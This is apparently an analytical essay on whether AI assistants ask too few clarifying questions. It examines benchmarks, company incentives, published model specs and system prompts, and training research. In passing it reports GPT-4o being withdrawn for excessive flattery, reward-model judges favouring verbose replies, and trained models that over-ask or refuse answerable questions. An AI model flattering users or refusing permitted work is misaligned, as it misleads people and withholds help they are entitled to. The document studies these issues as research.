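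Benchmarks also discourage questions. On SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, the agent gets a real bug report and the project's code, and software checks whether its fix works. There is no user in the test, so an agent that stops to ask a question fails the task. In 2024, software developers reviewing a sample of these tasks for OpenAI flagged 38.3% as underspecified. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released a set of 500 tasks that left out the badly specified ones. This was reasonable, because it is unfair to penalize an agent for failing to guess, but it means that agents get no credit on the new set for noticing that a request is missing information.

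Users can rate a response before they know whether it helped. The manager can click thumbs-up as soon as the slides appear, days before finding out at the board meeting that they answer the wrong question. Companies do use these ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that an added training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

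Retention, the share of customers who keep coming back, is a fairer measure because it can fall when users have to redo work. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that it also watched whether they returned. This resembles the measure that Bing adopted after bad search results had raised its revenue. But retention is probably too blunt to show the value of a single clarifying question. A customer may cancel a subscription for many reasons, and the company would need a long experiment to connect the cancellation with a question that its assistant did not ask months earlier.

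### Companies that want more conversation

A company that wants people to spend longer with its assistant has a reason to want the assistant to ask questions, since each one invites another message. But the questions that best serve this goal come after the work is done. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes an exchange from September 2026 in which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner. Claude ended its reply by offering to add the child's name or age or to match the colours to the party. The offer might well have improved the banner, but it also kept the conversation going, and its wording doesn't show which purpose it served.

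Both companies have written rules against prolonging conversations for their own sake. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the published system prompt for an earlier version of the same model, told Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it. (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages, but the prompts are in English.) Willison's automated comparison of the two prompts found that the Fable 5.1 version had dropped this rule. A narrower rule remained, telling Claude not to try for another turn when a user is ready to stop.

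So an engagement goal could lead the assistant to ask more questions without making it any better at learning what people want. It may only offset the effect of the pressure for speed on the number of questions.

### The company's version of the decision rule

By the rule for asking, the user gains from a question when p × r × L, the average loss that it prevents, is greater than C, the cost of asking. A company might apply the same rule with different weights. Let a be the share of the error's cost that the company counts, and b the share of the question's cost that it counts. It then asks when

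p × r × aL > bC

Suppose the company counts all the inconvenience of a question but only a tenth of the inconvenience of rework. It has some reason to do so, because the question interrupts the user inside the product, where the company's software records the delay and whether the user leaves. Much of the rework happens elsewhere, when the manager opens the slides in PowerPoint and fixes them by hand.

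In the slides example, asking takes the user 2 minutes and saves 10.8 on average, a net gain of 8.8 minutes. The company counts only a tenth of the saving, or 1.08 minutes, against the same 2 minutes, so the assistant doesn't ask. Asking benefits the user once the assistant's chance of guessing wrong exceeds about 6%, but it benefits the company only above 56%.

More generally, the user gains from any question that saves more time than it takes, but a company with these weights wants only questions that save more than ten times the time they take. The slides question saves 5.4 times the time it takes, so the user would benefit from it but the company wouldn't want it asked. Both would skip a question that saves less time than it takes, such as one about the typeface, and both would want one that saves twenty times the time it takes.

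No company has published its weights, and the result depends heavily on them. If the company in the example counted 19% of the rework instead of 10%, it would want the slides question too. The cost of computing can also change the result under a flat subscription. The company is 0.92 minutes short of wanting to ask, which is worth 46 cents if it values a manager's time at $30 an hour. Asking saves it 81 cents on average by avoiding a repeat of the $3 job, so the assistant would ask. If the job cost only $1, the saving would be 27 cents, and the assistant would guess.

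How much of a user's loss a company takes into account probably also depends on the kind of error. The share is close to zero for mistakes that the user never discovers. If an agent wipes a customer's files, the company could count more than the customer's whole loss, because it also faces bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. A company that followed only its own interest would therefore take more care to avoid wrong deletions and payments than to avoid making slides that miss the point.

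### OpenAI's Model Spec

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules bind everybody, while OpenAI, developers or users can change the rules below them. The lowest level consists of "guidelines", which the context of a conversation can override without an explicit instruction.

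Under the main passage on unclear requests, which is in a root section, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Under another root section, it should avoid unnecessary or trivial questions and assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person. For the board slides, this seems to recommend a deck with a note about what the assistant assumed. Whether it should ask about the hiring freeze first depends on what "as appropriate" means, and OpenAI sets no threshold.

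OpenAI has stricter requirements for assistants that act as agents. When a user's goals are unclear, these assistants should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The assistant and the user should also share a "scope of autonomy", an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. OpenAI wants this understanding to resolve the most important uncertainties about what the user wants without needless interruptions.

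In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf and flights from San Francisco, and to put everything on a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant replies with a short plan that fills in details the user didn't mention, including a preference for non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. It asks for corrections, and the user can make all of them in one reply.

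In another example, the user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails. The good response offers to archive the emails instead of deleting them and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. This makes a wrong guess both less likely and less harmful. By contrast, when a user has switched on automatic code changes and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, the good response just fixes it.

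OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because people then learn to approve everything. This is a sound reason to limit permission prompts, but it applies less to clarifying questions, which a user can't answer properly by clicking "yes" out of habit.

The Spec contains a root rule that the assistant must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In the accompanying example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should say that the free plan may still be enough. The rule would stop a model from selling subscriptions, but it could not by itself stop commercial pressure from reducing questions. A model can learn to ask too few questions because people rated quick results highly, even if it has no aim of raising revenue.

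OpenAI has made a broader promise that does apply to the company. Its March commentary, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A promise is limited evidence, but this one counts against the charge that companies knowingly sacrifice elicitation to make money. However, OpenAI decides for itself what benefits the user, and its staff could sincerely believe that asking fewer questions does.

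OpenAI gives developers who build on its models a good deal of freedom. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier edition of the spec, and guidelines are the easiest principles to override. OpenAI's general argument for this freedom is that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. Ramirez and Brill gave the main objection to this kind of argument in the Apple case, where parents could not punish a company for a purchase window they didn't know about. Similarly, users can't easily punish a developer whose assistant failed to ask a question unless they realise what the question would have changed.

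The Spec is also a target, which OpenAI usually sets up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI acknowledges that training can fall behind the Spec or teach something that conflicts with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, measured the gap with 596 short test conversations, which another model graded on a scale of one to seven. Responses that scored six or seven counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The public tests cover only text conversations, not agents, so they don't show whether the models negotiate a scope before booking a trip.

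### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's prompting guides give developers sample instructions to paste into their own products. Of these documents, the GPT-5 guide from August 2025 contains the bluntest instruction against asking questions. A sample prompt for making agents more persistent tells the agent not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, since the agent can always adjust later. The prompt tells it to pick the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and record it for the user to read afterwards.

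That prompt is an option for developers who want such an agent, not GPT-5's default behavior, and the same guide offers other prompts for making an agent less eager. The guide also recommends varying the threshold by tool. A shopping agent should ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before using checkout or payment tools than before searching, and a coding agent should do the same before deleting a file than before searching one. This follows the decision rule, with each tool's threshold depending on how harmful a mistake would be.

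The weak point is that the agent can adjust later only if the user objects before much work depends on its assumption.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives milder advice for a later model. Its sample personality for a "steady task-focused assistant" tells the model to prefer making progress when a request is clear enough to attempt. The model should ask only when missing information would "materially change the answer" or carry a real risk, and should keep each question narrow. The first condition comes close to the value of information, but it leaves out the burden of asking, which would matter if the manager had gone home for the night.

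In a second sample personality, for a more expressive assistant, OpenAI tells the model to ask good questions while a problem is "blurry" and then to be decisive. For slides and similar drafts with little evidence behind them, OpenAI suggests using placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions instead of inventing specifics. It also recommends decision rules rather than absolute rules about when to ask for clarification. OpenAI's companion page, *Model guidance*, tells developers of coding agents to be explicit about when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

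OpenAI's two sample prompts do different jobs. One is for an agent that should finish a task without supervision, and the other is for an assistant that talks to customers. Their different advice about questions therefore doesn't show that OpenAI went from discouraging questions to encouraging the useful ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide also suggests starting long tasks with a short message that acknowledges the request and states the first step, because this can make the product feel more responsive "without changing the underlying task". Buell and Norton's travel site gained goodwill in a similar way. An opening message such as "I'll build a 20-minute review of the third quarter" would also let the manager catch a wrong guess at the start. "I'll start by looking at your previous decks" would feel just as responsive but wouldn't show what the assistant thinks the slides are for.

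### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see what it tells the model about asking questions and when those instructions change. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared two of these prompts in April 2026 and found a new section on when to act and when to clarify. According to that section, people who leave out minor details usually want Claude to try right away; they want "not to be interviewed first".

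The full text is in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). Anthropic instructed Claude to ask at the start only if a request was "genuinely unanswerable" without the missing information, for example because it mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. If a tool such as a calendar or a search could settle the ambiguity, Claude was to use it before asking. Once Claude had started a task, it was to continue until it had given a complete answer.

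This is good advice for minor details, and looking things up first is nearly always right. It works less well for details that are important but don't prevent an answer. Claude could easily make slides for Thursday's board meeting without knowing whether they should propose a hiring freeze. Read literally, the prompt tells Claude to do so, which would lose the manager an expected 8.8 minutes. Claude would also learn the goal only after finishing, when Gulati and colleagues found it least useful. A defender could reply that a deck's purpose isn't a minor detail, so the section's opening sentence doesn't cover it, but the word "only" in the next sentence makes that reading harder to support.

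Anthropic left the section out of the prompt it published six weeks later for the next model (*Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026), and by November it had also removed the section from the prompt for Opus 4.7. Anthropic kept the milder instruction, already in the April prompt, that Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification.

| Date of the prompt (2026) | Model | Instructions about asking |
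|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Attempt first; ask at the start only if the request is unanswerable; use tools before asking; try to ask no more than one question per reply |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Attempt first; no more than one question per reply; search for personal details before asking for them |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Attempt first; no more than one question per reply |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Attempt first; no limit on the number of questions |
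| 9 November | Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Attempt first; no more than one question per reply; ask for a child's age and weight if the user gives neither |

Anthropic dropped the limit of one question in September, in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but still had it in November for two other models. These prompts show no steady trend towards more or fewer questions, but all of them include the instruction to attempt an answer first.

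The November exception in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) requires Claude to ask for both age and weight if someone wants a dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child and has given neither. Anthropic explains that a small error can cause real harm to an infant. As the decision rule recommends, Anthropic drops its usual preference where a wrong guess is dangerous and accepts two questions in one reply.

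The same prompt uses a different order for voting. If people want help deciding how to vote and haven't described their views, Claude gives a short neutral rundown and then asks what matters most to them. This is a sensible way to elicit a preference they may not have formed yet. In a chat, an attempt like this takes the user a few seconds to read, but the case for making an attempt before asking gets weaker as the attempt gets longer.

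Anthropic's published prompts don't cover a large part of its products. According to its *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The prompt updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface. Willison adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work, or the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. When he asked Claude to list its tools in April, one was called "ask_user_input_v0". The name suggests that Anthropic had built a tool for Claude to put questions to users, and the instructions for using it would be better evidence of the company's policy than the line about interviews.

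### Why it is hard to find a motive in these documents

Both companies lean towards acting rather than asking, and both give the user's interest as the reason. Anthropic's April prompt appeals to what the person typically wants, and OpenAI calls it impractical to require confirmation for every step. Neither company cites data in these documents. OpenAI has also claimed that users want more clarification. Its post *sharing the latest model spec*, about an earlier edition, lists clarifying assumptions and uncertain details among the requests OpenAI had heard and acted on.

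An instruction like Anthropic's may have another innocent explanation. In a commentary on the Claude 4 prompt, Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did the stupid thing they forbid. On this reading, a test version of Opus 4.7 asked too many questions, and Anthropic wrote the section to correct that, whatever the effect on its income. This would also explain why Anthropic left the section out of later models' prompts, if those models no longer had the habit. It is harder to explain why Anthropic also removed it from the prompt for Opus 4.7, the model that supposedly had the habit. Anthropic may have found the wording too strong, or it may just have been shortening the prompt, which it rewrote more tersely throughout.

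Users are unlikely to learn from the assistant why it didn't ask. The Opus 4.8 prompt tells Claude not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, because people can't see the prompt and find such remarks confusing. A manager who complains that Claude should have asked about the hiring freeze will probably get an apology that doesn't mention the instruction to attempt the task first.

Caution about irreversible actions, the most reassuring thing in these documents, doesn't settle the question either. A company would tell its agents to check before deleting files or spending money whether it cared only about its users or only about itself, because such mistakes harm users and attract bad press. OpenAI includes protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the three goals at the start of the Model Spec, and it has no need to hide this, since its interests and its users' mostly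 coincide on irreversible actions.

The interests of companies and users diverge over moderately serious errors that affect the user and attract no attention, such as producing the wrong slide deck. The instructions for handling these cases differ. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 favours going ahead. The sample prompt for GPT-5.5 favours asking, because the purpose of the slides would materially change them. The Model Spec permits either, provided the assistant states what it assumed. If companies were systematically instructing assistants to skip questions that help users but hurt the company, their instructions would probably agree more than this.

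Better evidence would come from companies' experiments comparing versions of an assistant, and from what their staff write about the results. The public knows about "friendly fraud" at Google and "Iliad" at Amazon because the Federal Trade Commission investigated both companies and quoted their internal language. No comparable record about clarifying questions has come out of an AI company. Instructions are also only one way a commercial preference could affect an assistant, and perhaps not the most important, because a model has already learned habits in training before it receives a system prompt.

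## Does training teach models not to ask?

Preference training can discourage models from asking questions even if nobody involved wants fewer of them, because raters usually judge one reply at a time, before the user has answered.

A rater who compares a finished deck with a question about the deck's purpose can see that the question leaves the manager with no slides and an answer to type. By the earlier figures, asking first raises the chance that the deck is right from 70% to 97%, but the rater can't see this improvement because the better deck hasn't been made yet.

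Raters also have trouble seeing what is wrong with the finished deck, because they rarely wrote the requests they judge. A tidy review of the quarter looks like a good answer to anyone who doesn't know that the manager wanted to propose a hiring freeze.

Training can then turn a moderate preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose raters prefer the deck to the question 80% of the time. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, the deck scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for drifting from its earlier behaviour, with a constant β setting the penalty's strength. Perfectly optimising the score minus this penalty multiplies the assistant's original odds of producing the deck by e^(1.39/β). If the assistant used to ask half the time and β is 0.5, those odds become 16 to 1. The assistant now asks about 6% of the time, although raters preferred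 the question 20% of the time.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), blame the training procedure, in which raters judge a single turn and may have different preferences from users. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had a model classify 600 real requests to a chatbot, and it marked about 23% as missing something critical. GPT-4 still answered most of these directly. In a simulated film-recommendation task, asking first produced no recommendations in the first reply, but the later ones matched the user's wishes better than immediate recommendations did. A rater who saw only the first reply would have ranked the two approaches in the wrong order. Direct answers didn't save the user any reading either. When a request lacked critical details, they were the longest replies, because GPT-4 filled them with explanations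 and extra suggestions.

This is good evidence that single-turn rating would undervalue questions, but weaker evidence that such rating made GPT-4 behave as it does, because Herlihy and colleagues studied only the finished model.

### What happened to questions during training

The first strong evidence about training itself comes from Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 300 conversations between people, covering emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave a model the preceding conversation and had it write its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then labelled the turns that contained a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment.

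In one lesson, a student compared being class leader to being president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, congratulated the student on the responsibility. Overall, teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In support conversations, humans asked them in 3.1% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

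To find out why, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and saved ten snapshots during each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. They then measured how closely each snapshot's use of questions matched people's, on a scale where 1 means the model asked exactly where people did and 0 means it agreed with them no more than chance would predict.

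Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement. Agreement fell as preference training went on, with correlations of R = −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

The correlation is strong, but it describes how steadily agreement fell, not how far. From the end of one training stage to the end of the next, agreement on clarifying questions went from about 0.12 to 0.10, with margins of error larger than either number. The share of turns with a clarifying question rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, which could easily be noise. So the result for Mistral is that the model placed clarifying questions less well after preference training, and it doesn't establish that they became rarer. Follow-up questions did seem to become rarer, falling from 20% of turns to 16%.

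A second test used Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on ratings from real people. Across the three kinds of turn, frequency fell by an average of 7.0% or 12.1%, depending on the training algorithm, and agreement with people fell by about 40% with either algorithm.

Shaikh and colleagues also examined UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset they had used for Mistral. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Some of these may have been closing offers like "Would you like more examples?", since the count includes every kind of question, and the rejected replies may have been worse for other reasons. But the figures do show the bias that the single-turn account predicts. UltraFeedback's ratings came from a model, so the bias can't have come directly from impatient customers.

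Telling a model to ask more is a poor substitute for training it well. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifying and follow-up questions, it asked follow-ups in 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for human supporters. Its few clarifying questions coincided with people's slightly less often than chance would predict. A company can probably change how often its assistant asks by adding a line to the system prompt, but it can't count on it to ask at the right moments.

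### How far newer models bear this out

Repeating the experiment on a current commercial model would require snapshots from before and after preference training, which companies seldom release. Tests of newer models have therefore mostly measured the finished product, so they can't show whether its behaviour comes from preference training or something else.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) reports that two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, asked a question on only 11.8% and 17.7% of a set of vague tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, asked on 64.7%. The percentages suggest that the set had just 17 tasks, on which the models asked 2, 3 and 11 times. Still, Qwen's developers had also used preference training, so the method does not inevitably stop a model from asking.

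*Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that the models that most often worked out what the user meant did not always ask well. Llama 4 Scout, for example, often succeeded, but only through long, inefficient conversations. This variation is hard to explain if preference training has a uniform effect.

More recent evidence suggests that automated raters reward the form of a reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and other models used as judges, and found that they preferred structured replies 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. The researchers traced such biases to the training data of widely used reward models. They didn't test clarifying questions, but a good one is usually a single short sentence with no headings or lists, so it would probably do badly with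 these judges.

### Rating the answer that follows the question

If raters stop too early, the obvious fix is to have them continue the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed that each rater answer the model's question and read the reply that follows before comparing it with the direct answer. They also proposed using several raters, since different people may mean different things by the same request.

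Suppose ten managers send the message about board slides. Seven want a review, and three want a case for a hiring freeze. Replying directly with a review satisfies seven, while asking first and then producing the right deck satisfies all ten, so training now favours the question. If all ten want a review, both replies satisfy everyone, and Zhang and colleagues break the tie in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

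The tie rule gives almost no weight to the user's time. If 99 managers out of 100 wanted a review, asking would still win by 100 to 99, although the question would interrupt 99 people to help one. The decision rule would allow the question only if getting a wrong deck were about a hundred times as bad as having to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on factual questions with several acceptable answers, using simulated users in place of human raters. They trained three small models to ask a question every time, and varied only how they ranked the candidate questions. The F1 scores below measure how well the model's answers match the correct ones, out of 100.

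| Model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on single-turn ratings | Asks, trained on the answer that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The method taught the models much more about what to ask than about when to ask. Both trained versions asked exactly one question per request, so the gain of about five points comes from asking better questions. Models trained to choose between asking and answering did less well, asking on 56% to 61% of requests and scoring between 24.3 and 29.1. The Llama 2 version scored 24.3, while a version that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4.

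The simulated users make the gains look larger than they would be with real users. Each simulated user knew the correct answer, and asking improved the results even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but a user who knows the answer can still give a hint, which people who ask factual questions in real life usually can't do.

A similar method suits requests where the right answer depends on the person. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary user, such as the owner of a struggling bistro in Brooklyn, and had it write an ideal answer to that user's request. Mistral 7B, which could not see the description, then held ten conversations with a model playing the user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained Mistral on it, and repeated the process.

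After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred Mistral's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The win rate fell to 65% or less when a different model played the user. GPT-4 had also written the ideal answers, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. Conversations had one to three rounds of questions, chosen at random, so Mistral didn't learn when to stop asking.

When Andukuri and colleagues trained Mistral on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on the ideal answers, its responses began to include made-up personal details that the user had never mentioned. Training it on good questions together with its own answers worked.

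### Giving each question a score

Later methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer can then score a question directly. Zhao and colleagues took exam questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, removed details needed for the correct answer, and listed what was missing. A second model played the user, checked each question against the list and assigned these rewards:

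| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers at a turn meant for gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that targets nothing missing | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Gives the correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

With these values, even a useless question earns more than an early answer. None of them accounts for the user's time either, so asking about every missing detail earns the most, however long the questions take to answer.

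On AskBench, the test that Zhao and colleagues built in the same way, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model could ask in at most two turns before it had to answer. It obtained every missing detail before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. Some of the improvement in accuracy did not come from asking, because the model's average score on the original, complete exam questions from the four sources also rose, from 56% to 74%.

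Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. In the set of vague and clear tasks, it answered all the clear ones directly before training but only 62.5% afterwards, probably five out of eight. That is too few tasks to estimate how often the model over-asks, but the change is what one would expect from the rewards.

A developer could adjust the penalties. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalizes models for irrelevant questions, lightly at first and more heavily as the user reveals more. It argues that a constant penalty would push models towards making assumptions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), removing the penalty for declining to answer answerable questions made the model better at spotting unanswerable ones, but the model also refused many more questions that it could have answered.

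### Scoring a question by what the reply reveals

Zhao and colleagues' method needs a list of missing details for every training question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this by measuring how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model, meaning one that training doesn't change, to estimate the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the user's reply u:

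information gain = log P(y* | conversation with u) − log P(y* | conversation without u)

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 60%, the gain in log probability is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the training reward is 0.3 times that, or 0.33. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user rephrased the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct one.

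This resembles the value of information, but it measures the probability of a correct answer, not the answer's worth to the user. It also doesn't cover requests where the model didn't ask. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one for each combination of the two rewards, and tested them on questions about financial documents. All four were also rewarded for the quality of the final answer.

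| Extra rewards | F1 | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus and penalties only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row suggests that judging the final answer isn't enough to teach a model to ask. The model in that row seldom asked, though it could have earned a higher reward by doing so, since the simulated user would have replied. It was trained from a model that never asked, and reinforcement learning can't reward questions a model doesn't ask.

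The full method still over-asks in the ordinary sense of the word. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, out of every 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would therefore go to people whose requests were already clear.

Li and colleagues also checked for over-asking on general knowledge questions. On one dataset, NQ Open, the model asked only 9.4% of the time, which they took as a sign of restraint. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of NQ Open questions ambiguous. The low rate might therefore mean that the model did not apply what it learned from financial documents to these questions.

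### Questions that people can answer

Software work adds another difficulty, because a user may not know what the agent needs. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question the user before a separate agent tried to fix a bug. They did not reward it for successful fixes, because each set of questions would have required a full run by the agent, with up to 30 steps, and they considered the computation impractical. Their reward was the average of four scores:

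- whether the questions avoided asking for information already in the bug report;
- whether they differed from one another and from stock questions;
- whether the user could answer them;
- whether they concerned the kinds of information that had mattered most to success in earlier tests, such as error messages.

| Who asks the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
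| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model fixed only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5. Its bigger advantage was that it asked 41% fewer questions. Even so, a simulated user with the full report could answer only about 37% of either model's questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the score for answerability, the agent fixed 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. This fits the decision rule, in which a question the user can't answer has no value, however important the missing detail is.

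Most of these experiments relied on simulated users, who are patient and usually know what they want. Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their training on people. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the share of those details it recovered by asking questions. With simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% for the same number of questions. When the model asked no questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the model hadn't simply become better at guessing.

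In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people took part in 456 sessions. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is the best evidence that such training helps real users, but it concerns only which questions to ask, because the assistant kept asking until the person stopped it or it reached 15 questions.

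Pranav M R and colleagues trained the model with a fixed number of questions, so it never had to learn when to stop asking. When they let it decide, again with simulated users, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing detail. Its questions also got longer, by 22 to 37 words each, which a simple count of questions would not show.

### Whether this is commercial pressure

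Single-turn rating explains much of why assistants ask too few questions, without assuming that developers wanted to please customers. Shaikh and colleagues were academics using public data, with no product to sell, yet their training made a model worse at timing its questions. A company could therefore have produced an assistant that asks too little just by following the standard training method, even without a commercial motive for doing so.

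Single-turn rating is faster and cheaper, though. Suppose a rater compares one direct answer with six possible questions. Under single-turn rating, the rater reads seven replies. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, the rater must also answer the six questions and read six more replies, for 19 steps instead of seven, and the company needs several raters to cover different readings of the request. For an agent that works for an hour, each comparison might require several hours of computing. A company in a hurry to release a model has good reason to choose single-turn rating, even if it has no view about whether assistants should ask questions.

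This excuse is weaker than it was in 2023. Simulated users can replace most of the human raters, and Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on eight high-end processors. They trained a small model on short tasks. Training a leading model would cost far more, but a large AI company could presumably afford to try. Some may already do so without outsiders knowing, since companies don't publish most of the details of their training.

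Once a company explicitly scores a model's questions during training, it has to decide how heavily to penalize needless questions and wrong guesses. A developer who cared mainly about speed could double the penalty for needless questions and get a model that asks less. Users couldn't learn this from the system prompt, and the staff who chose the number might honestly regard it as a technical setting.

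## Do the assistants people use today ask too little?

Outsiders can't see how a company weighs clarifying questions against wrong guesses during training, but they can study how the finished assistant behaves. Records of real use show how often it asks, and tests using requests with known missing information show whether it asks when it should.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude rate how complex the user's goal was in each of 500,000 sessions and note when Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification and when the user interrupted it. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't check these transcripts by hand.

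On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but the increase was smaller. Overall, Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That would fit the decision rule, but nobody checked whether any particular question was worth asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting, may have affected the results. Because Claude did the classifying, every figure also depends on how one model identifies clarifying questions.

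Anthropic also listed the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% is clearly about what the user wants. The 35% is harder to interpret because a choice between a quick patch and a full redesign depends on the user's priorities, but many users won't care which of two code libraries the agent picks. So between 13% and 48% of the stops were attempts to elicit intent. The 11% were permission prompts.

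People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). They interrupted in 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, so interruptions for this reason occurred in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. A well-timed question might have prevented some of them.

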